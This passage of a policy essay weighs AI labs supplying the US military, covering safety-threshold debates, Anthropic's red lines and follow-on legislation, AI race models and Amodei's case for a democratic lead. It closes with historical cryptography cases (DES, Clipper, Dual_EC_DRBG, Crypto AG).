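The common causes probably account for most of the change, though imitation may have made some companies move sooner. If Anthropic had abstained, there would have been one less respectable example to follow, but OpenAI had already dropped its ban, and Microsoft and Amazon were established defense suppliers. The customer also seems to have had little need for a careful lab's reputation. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May deals, had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren, so it had no public safety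 record to offer.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety-focused labs have normalized a lower standard of proof, which is a more general change than normalizing sales to armies. They use "risk threshold" to mean the level of risk above which someone has to act. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

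Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that society, through its democratic institutions, should decide whether to accept it. No government has yet made that decision for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs and "AI safety" organizations have set their own thresholds instead, which leaves people who build the systems to decide how many deaths are tolerable. By their account, the labs and organizations justify these thresholds by citing the danger of losing a race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence.

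The second part of the argument concerns the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system meets a set risk threshold in one particular use. One established scale has four levels. The lowest allows a safety system to fail up to 10% of the time when it is needed, and the highest allows no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the labs use the term for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. They call this "safety revisionism".

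An official who sees familiar terms may assume that a product has passed the tests those terms usually imply, and approve it. Once the military accepts a lower standard, that standard can spread to policing, energy and border control, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other. Khlaaf and Myers West also think the vague use of "safety" made safety easier to dismiss. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Power plants, however, depend on safety engineering to be reliable.

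The argument about vocabulary is persuasive, because a commander cannot use a lab's test for catastrophic misuse to estimate how often a model will misidentify a building. The labs could reply that they designed those tests for dangers with no accident record, for which a precise failure rate would be guesswork. That justifies using the tests for those dangers, but the tests are still not evidence that a model is safe to use in targeting.

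The causal claim is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an official who approved a military system because a lab had called it safe. They do show that the Pentagon lowered its standards. Its task force on generative AI chose to evaluate general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced the task force. According to Warren, the only evidence of success the Pentagon offered in May 2026 was usage, including more than 1.3 million users. The Pentagon was in such a hurry that it might have accepted weak evidence from any supplier.

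Khlaaf also saw early where the labs' policies were heading. When OpenAI dropped its military ban in 2024, she told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law" over safety. Two years later, Hegseth made legality the only standard for Pentagon contracts.

### How two limits became a public issue

Defenders of participation can reply that Anthropic's work for the Pentagon made military use of AI seem less normal. Because the company was already a supplier when it refused to drop its red lines, the refusal led to a national public confrontation. Before 2026, mass surveillance with AI and fully autonomous weapons had been mostly a specialist concern.

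One rival, OpenAI, adopted similar language at once. On February 27 Altman said that the company's agreement included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Still, OpenAI evidently thought it had to mention the two limits when it announced the deal. The Pentagon described the May agreements only as covering "lawful operational use", so there is little sign that the language spread much further.

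Congress reacted within weeks, and by March 11 Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) connected the bill to the Anthropic dispute. On March 17 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand later proposed a similar bill.

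These sponsors are all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate. But in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included related limits in its draft of the annual defense bill, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee approved them. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin took their inclusion as a sign of bipartisan agreement, because controversial measures do not usually make it into the initial text.

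The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would go well beyond current law. The draft would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which largely repeats the Pentagon's existing directive. Slotkin's bill used much the same phrase, as *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* noted. Putting the phrase into law would prevent a defense secretary from deleting it, but would not define "appropriate". The draft would also need more than a committee's approval to become law.

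The dispute was probably one cause of this legislation, though Hegseth's January order and the war with Iran also gave Congress reasons to act. But a lab may not have had to supply the military to get this result. Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 also made military AI a public issue, though it led to a company pledge that lasted less than seven years, while Anthropic's refusal has at least helped produce a draft law. The Pentagon created most of the publicity by banning Anthropic, and the company could not have counted on that when it first sold Claude to the government. A lab deciding whether to supply the military should weigh this benefit by how likely it is to provoke a similar fight.

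Polling shows considerable support for Anthropic's position. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults on February 25, two days before the ban, for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that, when asked to choose, 53% favored letting AI companies restrict how their technology is used, while 29% wanted to require full access for the military. Democrats supported the companies' right to set limits more than Republicans did (58% to 43%). Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% thought penalizing Anthropic was government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary.

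In March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. In a poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, about three quarters of respondents supported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But EMI Research Solutions (2026), a survey company, found opinion on the dispute evenly divided a couple of months later. People may find it easier to support a limit than to take a company's side against the military.

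None of this shows that the dispute changed anyone's mind. In a 2025 Gallup survey, before the confrontation, 48% of Americans already opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in foreign conflicts. Measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after February 2026. The polls do suggest that two years of sales by well-known labs had not made the most controversial uses seem normal to the public.

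The attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons may have made other military uses easier to accept. ITIF's question gave those two as examples of what a company might ban, and the Senate's draft focuses on much the same uses. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve would probably satisfy the draft's requirement of human judgment, even if the officer had only seconds to decide. Warren did ask Hegseth how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information. But in the public argument over Anthropic's red lines, both sides accepted that the company would support targeting. Such support would have been difficult to defend under OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 policies.

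## Does supplying the military speed up an AI race?

Supplying the military could also make AI development more dangerous. In a race, developers or states cut precautions because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Military sales could speed up such a race by giving labs more money to build with or by frightening China into hurrying, and a badly tested AI system could endanger everyone, not just people on the battlefield. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that democracies need a lead over authoritarian states and that supplying democracies' armed forces helps to protect it.

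### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

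A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with any safety level below 0.7. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6, where overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the laggard. The laggard would need a safety level below 0.3 to win, so its expected payoff would be less than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win. With the leader's safety at 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance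 of disaster rises to 70%.

In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Both sides of the argument over military supply can use this formula. Critics fear that supplying the military increases hostility, while Amodei hopes that it protects the lead. If it increased hostility by 20% and the lead by 10%, the leader's safety would fall by about 8%.

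The table gives the chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

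Greater hostility always increases the danger. Extra teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks by cutting corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell when a gamble would benefit them. Learning about rivals can lower or raise the risk, depending on the other conditions. In the table, it lowers the risk when hostility is moderate. But if capabilities range up to 2 instead of 1 and hostility is at its maximum, the risk for two teams is 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know both capabilities.

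In this model the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably a better score wins. A team ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. When luck matters a lot, teams gain little by cutting corners, so they take more care.

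Knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In one simulation with hostility at 0.9, decisiveness had to be above about 6. Otherwise knowing is safer, because teams that learn they are far behind stop taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that when an autocracy cares less about disasters, a democracy racing against it takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy.

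Both models assume a race for one enormous prize, which a chatbot that fills in army forms would not provide, so their percentages are not forecasts. The models are still useful for identifying what military sales would have to change to make a race more dangerous: the gap between rivals, their hostility, or their belief that a small lead will decide everything.

### Money, protection and urgency

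Revenue from military contracts has little effect on the pace of the race. Even at its full value, Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth less than one day's growth in the company's sales at the rate they were rising after February 2026. A contract worth $1 billion a year would have been about 2% of the company's revenue in June, or roughly five days' growth at the slower third-quarter rate. The commercial market is a much stronger reason to hurry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put the money to be made from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year".

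State protection could matter more, because a government that relies on a lab might spare it from regulation or help guard its models against spies. But supplying the Pentagon did not protect Anthropic from a government-wide ban. The federal government has also helped AI companies without asking them to serve the military. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for data centers, and that July, President Trump ordered faster permits for them.

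Priority access to computing power may be the largest material advantage of supplying the military. The Defense Production Act lets the government put defense orders ahead of commercial ones, and a lab that got scarce chips this way could train its next model months earlier. But military demand still seems small. GenAI.mil had about 1.3 million users in May 2026, less than 0.2% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. Most military demand is also for running existing models, which does not speed up training new ones. Demand could grow, since Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for allied democracies to build enough computing capacity for classified AI.

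Urgency among officials is harder to measure. In the model with luck, teams cut corners when they believe that a small lead will be decisive, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress can therefore create unnecessary risk. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, and a defense secretary who believes that has a reason to skip any test that takes a month.

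Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race could weaken the United States, because adversaries can exploit flaws in models that the military adopts before engineers have checked them. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon.

The government remained interested in Mythos during its ban on Anthropic, which suggests that a lab can create urgency about AI without selling to the military. Amodei wrote that Mythos proved AI models now have "global and national strategic consequence". Officials appear to respond mainly to what the models can do. Military contracts probably add to the urgency by giving more officers direct experience with the models, but nobody has measured by how much.

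### Does China respond to American deployments?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of these documents from the past three years. PLA units have asked for systems that use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate text, extract information, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, train for cyberattacks or support "psychological attack".

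Other researchers found the same interest. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen such requests from that year but could not verify all of those Jamestown counted. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thought it very likely that the PLA also used models from Meta and OpenAI for intelligence work.

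A unit that requests a system may never receive a working one. McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents cannot reveal how widely the PLA uses AI. But the PLA's requests cover a range of tasks much like the Pentagon's, so American restraint alone would not keep language models out of war.

None of these findings links a Chinese purchase to a particular American deployment. A PLA unit was seeking access to Nvidia's advanced A100 chips through a supplier in July 2024, months before Claude reached Palantir's classified platform. The demand for DeepSeek followed the company's own progress. In March 2026, the PLA supplier DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. The PLA seems to buy technology that the civilian market has recently made possible.

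American companies have therefore probably helped the PLA more through their ordinary business than by provoking it with Pentagon contracts. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese developers used American-designed chips to train many of the models the PLA requested. Developers also reportedly used distillation, training a model on another model's answers. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls cover, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

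The PLA may still react to American military AI in general. Many Chinese strategists expect whichever side adopts AI better to gain an advantage, and they hope AI will help China close the gap with the US military. The dated requests that McFaul and Bresnick quote all come from before the war with Iran, in which Maven's role became very public. A jump in requests after February 2026 that new Chinese models couldn't fully explain would be much better evidence of a reaction.

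American reactions to China are easier to document. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, the Georgetown center where McFaul and Bresnick work, cited China's rapid prototyping as a reason for US leaders to reform defense purchasing and experiment faster. Meta and Google also mentioned foreign competition when they loosened their rules on military use.

A state can also react to progress its rival has not made. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. Boasts about AI on the battlefield, including by companies selling it, could mislead Beijing in the same way.

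### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei described an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and it would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

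In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explains why he thinks the lead matters so much. A dictator today needs many people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. AI would remove that limit, since drones could suppress dissent and a model could read everyone's messages. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against these tools. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. He concludes that an authoritarian country must not reach that stage first.

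He considers stopping development "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would continue, and no one could enforce an agreement on them. He would instead deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. A common legal framework would restrain competition among the democracies' own companies.

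Anthropic supplies defense and intelligence agencies as part of this strategy. Amodei thinks democracies can ultimately answer threats from autocracies only by becoming militarily stronger than them. He supports using AI for national defense in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

His June 2026 essay added that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and coordinate their safety rules to join the coalition. In return, they would share chips and defend one another. *The IAEA Solution* gives some formal support to such a bargain. It describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact even if nobody enforces it.

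The PLA's documents also support the case for chip controls. If China's military depends on civilian labs, and those labs depend on American-designed chips, restricting those chips should slow both the labs and the military. But many of the requests specify domestic technology, and Chinese companies are moving to Huawei's chips, so the effect may fade.

But the argument conflates a lead in building AI with a lead in using it for war. The buffer comes mainly from chip controls, which do not require any lab to sell to the Pentagon. Putting Claude into Maven may help deter an attack, but it does not give Anthropic's researchers an extra month to test the next model. Someone could accept Amodei's plan for slowing down and still think Anthropic should not do military work.

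### Replies to the case for a lead

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps one state considers defensive look like aggression to another. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that planners, scientists and politicians often judge the same uncertain situation differently, which makes these misreadings more likely.

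China has no reason to trust that a coalition seeking military superiority will use it only for defense. Amodei himself worries that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, which countries rely on to deter attacks. A Chinese planner who took this seriously would have reason to build more weapons or sabotage the leading AI project. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may attack to prevent a rival's technology from shifting the balance of power.

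A large lead may also fail to make the country behind more cautious. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the country behind is weak, that country uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces the risk when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high, so Amodei's plan works best against a rival that could tolerate losing.

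He could reply that the dilemma already exists, since China wants advanced military AI whatever one American company does. That is a good answer to the claim that abstaining would bring peace, but it does not show that seeking superiority is safer than seeking parity.

The leader also might not use its lead to work on safety. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead in missiles, but it kept building them and had more than 1,000 by 1965. In December 2025 the Trump administration gave up part of the American lead in AI for commercial reasons when it opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he proposed.

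In the race model, a national lead may not produce caution, because a lab's safety depends on its distance from the nearest rival, which may be in the same city. Suppose an American lab is 0.05 ahead of another American lab and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese one, with e at 1 for all of them. Its safety is 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95%. If a law made all the American labs take the same precautions, they would act as one team with a lead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60%.

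Amodei's common legal framework is meant to have this effect, so his argument depends on Congress or regulators creating one. Without binding rules, a lead over China gives competing American labs little reason to slow down. In June he proposed that outside testing be mandatory for the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. He also thought policymakers were more open to regulation than before.

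Amodei accepts much of the third objection, which is about the abuse of power within democracies. AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the people who now stand in the way of abuse, and he thinks some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

His proposed safeguards include giving courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, banning such weapons at home and stopping the government from buying bulk personal data. But suppliers have already accepted "any lawful use" clauses, and American law still has large gaps on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the military gets the tools years before Congress adopts the safeguards, the danger of abuse at home will be greatest during those years. Khlaaf and West argue that letting technologists decide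 which risks the public must bear is itself autocratic, even when the stated aim is to keep democracies ahead.

### Can one lab change the pace?

All these effects depend on what happens when one lab leaves. Suppose that military sales by four labs together bring a dangerous kind of AI forward by 40 days, with each lab responsible for ten. If competitors made up 90% of a departing lab's contribution (a replacement rate of 0.9), its departure would delay that AI by one day. The contract money would also go to competitors, which could slightly narrow a careful lab's lead or widen a careless one's.

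The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's case. If Claude's military use gives democracies some advantage over China and rivals would supply 90% of it anyway, Anthropic adds only the other 10%. Amodei's argument against stopping also assumes that labs are largely replaceable, since he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". A lab that dismisses the racing objection because rivals would replace it cannot also claim the whole democratic lead as its own contribution.

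If another company would probably supply the military when a lab refuses, that does not weaken the claim that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. An AI race affects that claim only if the two suppliers would behave differently during the race. For example, a supplier that exaggerated its product's effect on the battlefield could alarm a rival state more than one that described it accurately.

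One lab's decision can still matter for a while when no other supplier has a comparable product. Claude had no comparable competitor on classified networks in early 2026, and Mythos may have had none when Anthropic announced it. Supplying the military during such a period could do the most to speed up a race, but also the most to give democracies an advantage. The lab then has to judge whether the new capability is more likely to deter a rival state or push it to catch up faster, and the PLA's published requests do not settle that question.

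## What happened when cryptographers worked with intelligence agencies

Most evidence about military AI is recent, and much of it is still secret. Cryptography has a longer record. Since the 1970s, several respected companies have worked on encryption with intelligence agencies, and declassified files, leaks and independent research have revealed much of what happened. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, so it can have reasons both to strengthen a company's product and to weaken it. The questions in each case are what the company contributed, what the agency got, who would have supplied it otherwise, and what later became public.

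### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, requested proposals for a cipher, or method of encryption, to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM, which had been developing encryption for cash machines, submitted the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros) by applying the same operation 16 times under a secret key. Each time, eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The NSA was involved in decisions that strengthened the tables but weakened the key by shortening it.

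The tables had to withstand an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine containing the secret key to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Comparing the two messages in a pair cancels out the key at each table's input, so the attacker can predict how the difference will probably spread and work back to the key. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how IBM's design team, which included Coppersmith, prepared for this. The team required that, for any input difference, at most a quarter of the possible pairs produce the same output difference. The attacker has to predict correctly at every table the difference reaches, which averages at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the tables behave roughly independently, the chance of being right at all of them is at most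 about one in 275 billion.

IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, because it worked against many other ciphers. Outside researchers discovered it independently in the late 1980s. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, reports that Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to the publisher. Their best attack on DES was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

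The tables (S-boxes) held up, but accounts differ on who improved them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA "indirectly assisted" and that IBM made all the decisions. But in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the NSA official Dickie George said, "We had to change the S-boxes".

According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the work. According to the same history, officials also asked whether a public standard could resist everything except a massive search of the keys, while leaving an opening for very sophisticated and expensive methods.

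In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion DES keys a second. EFF reported that the machine found the right key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of all possible keys. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
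| 48 bits (the NSA's proposal) | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits (the standard) | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits (before the cut) | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |

Outside critics had warned about the key's length before the government adopted DES. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could search all the keys in between six months and ten years. The Senate committee found that most scientists it consulted considered DES adequate for at least five to ten years, but the government did not adopt a successor until 2001. Critics also suspected, apparently wrongly, that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables. IBM could not reassure them because the NSA had asked it not to discuss what it had learned while the agency was testing the cipher.

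If IBM had refused to take part, the government would probably still have had a cipher. The NSA had planned to design one itself if no acceptable proposal arrived, and had started work on one. George said the agency decided not to submit its own cipher because people wouldn't have trusted it. IBM therefore contributed credibility as well as engineering. Its involvement may also have made the cipher safer, since an NSA design might have had the 48-bit key the agency wanted. Of the four cases, this one most supports the claim that a careful supplier is better than the alternative, even though IBM accepted a shorter key than it might have used on its own.

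### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly planned an alternative. AT&T agreed to replace DES with the government's new Clipper chip and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. EPIC's *The Clipper Papers* lists a top secret FBI memo about using the chip in AT&T's device. The memo dates from December 1992, almost four months before the White House announced Clipper.

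Clipper offered stronger encryption than DES, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. A wiretap would work as follows:

1. Each chip has a serial number and a permanent key. Two federal agencies hold half of the key each.
2. At the start of a call, the chips agree on a temporary key. Each then sends a package containing its serial number, the temporary key (encrypted with its permanent key) and a 16-bit checksum, which lets the other chip test whether the package is valid.
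3. A chip refuses to decrypt the call until it has received a valid package.
4. An agent with legal authorization records the call and opens the package with a key shared by all Clipper chips. The agent sends the serial number to the two agencies, combines their halves of the permanent key, and uses it to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Froomkin (1996) pointed out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that an agent who had obtained a device's permanent key could also decrypt every later call from it. The safeguards were only procedures, which the government could change at any time, perhaps without telling anyone.

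In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so about one random package in 65,536 would pass the test. A user could try random packages on a chip until it accepted one, then send that package in place of the real one. The chip at the other end would decrypt the call normally, but an agent who opened the package would find nothing useful.

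Blaze could do this work because the NSA had given him sample hardware and agreed that he could publish his results. Some AT&T executives did not understand why he would want to publish them, but Bell Labs managers defended him. A company can therefore supply the government and still let its researchers expose problems with the product, at least if its research division is that independent.

People disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who argued that bypassing the escrow took considerable effort and that Blaze's paper did not question the security the chip gave its users. That is true, but Blaze showed that Clipper did not guarantee the wiretap access the government had designed it to provide.

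By then, opposition to Clipper was strong. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments the government received were positive. More than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition, and 80% of Americans in a March 1994 poll opposed the chip. AT&T, which was selling the only full product based on Clipper, joined other technology companies in a letter to President Clinton expressing concern about the program.

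Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow". Blaze himself thought key escrow would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and Clipper required expensive hardware when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* adds legal challenges, conflicts over legislation and companies' fear of losing global growth to the causes, and notes that earlier studies did little to establish how much each factor contributed. The government tried revised versions until 1996 and had given up by the end of the decade.

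The replacement argument would have been a poor defense of AT&T's decision. No other company finished a full Clipper product, and AT&T's cooperation took a device without escrow off the market. The need for wiretap access also proved smaller than officials had feared, at least for a while. Blaze cites a federal report that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in one year, and that the encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. That was before Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default.

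Outside opponents of Clipper had an advantage that opponents of military AI lack. Clipper could succeed only if private customers bought it, and they refused. A classified AI system can succeed with the government as its only customer.

### RSA Security and Dual_EC_DRBG

RSA Security was one of Clipper's best-known opponents. Its president, James Bidzos, said in the 1990s that "the NSA must see that they're losing the battle". A decade later the company adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator promoted by the NSA, as the default in its BSAFE software, which other companies used to add encryption to their products.

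Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC generates these numbers using two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number s means adding together s copies of the point. The result is easy to compute, but recovering s from it is practically impossible when the numbers are large enough.

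The generator keeps a secret number s. It produces output from the point s × Q and calculates its next secret number from s × P. Now suppose that whoever chose the points secretly picked a number d such that P = d × Q. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one block of output can reconstruct s × Q. The generator drops 16 bits from each block, but that leaves only about 65,536 possibilities to try. The eavesdropper then multiplies by d:

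d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. Someone who knows only P and Q can't calculate d, so only the person who created the back door can use it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, included Dual_EC in a 2006 standard. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door in a short conference talk. They did not accuse anyone of creating one, since nobody could tell from the two points whether the designer knew d. They recommended generating new random points, which would have removed the danger.

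RSA kept Dual_EC as its default for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, pointed to a deliberate weakness in the standard. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC, and RSA told its customers to stop. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. It also reported that the NSA had cited early use of Dual_EC within the government when it argued for NIST's approval.

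RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into its software. It said it had chosen Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, when doubts arose in 2007. RSA did not say in the denial whether the NSA had paid it. RSA may well have been deceived, but its account also shows how little it checked, since it trusted NIST, which had itself trusted the NSA.

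Someone other than its creator can take over a back door once it is released, as appears to have happened at Juniper Networks. Juniper's firewalls used Dual_EC with a different Q. The company said that a second generator would disguise the output, but a programming error let the raw output through. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its software. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, presumably with one for which they knew d, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government, and that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Juniper's use of Dual_EC. If Bloomberg's report is right, a design that an American agency had promoted helped a foreign state spy on Juniper's customers.

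The NSA could have approached other companies, and several did include Dual_EC in their products. But few customers would have chosen it, because it was much slower than the alternatives. RSA's contribution mattered because it made Dual_EC the default, and people trusted RSA's judgment partly because of its stand against Clipper. The replacement rate for RSA's contribution was probably well below 1.

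### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Switzerland's neutrality helped make the company a trusted supplier for governments that did not want to buy from a superpower. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used internal intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The German service left in the 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

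The agencies rigged many of the machines so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The CIA's history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The operation gave the United States information on Iran during the 1979 hostage crisis and helped Britain during the 1982 Falklands War with Argentina.

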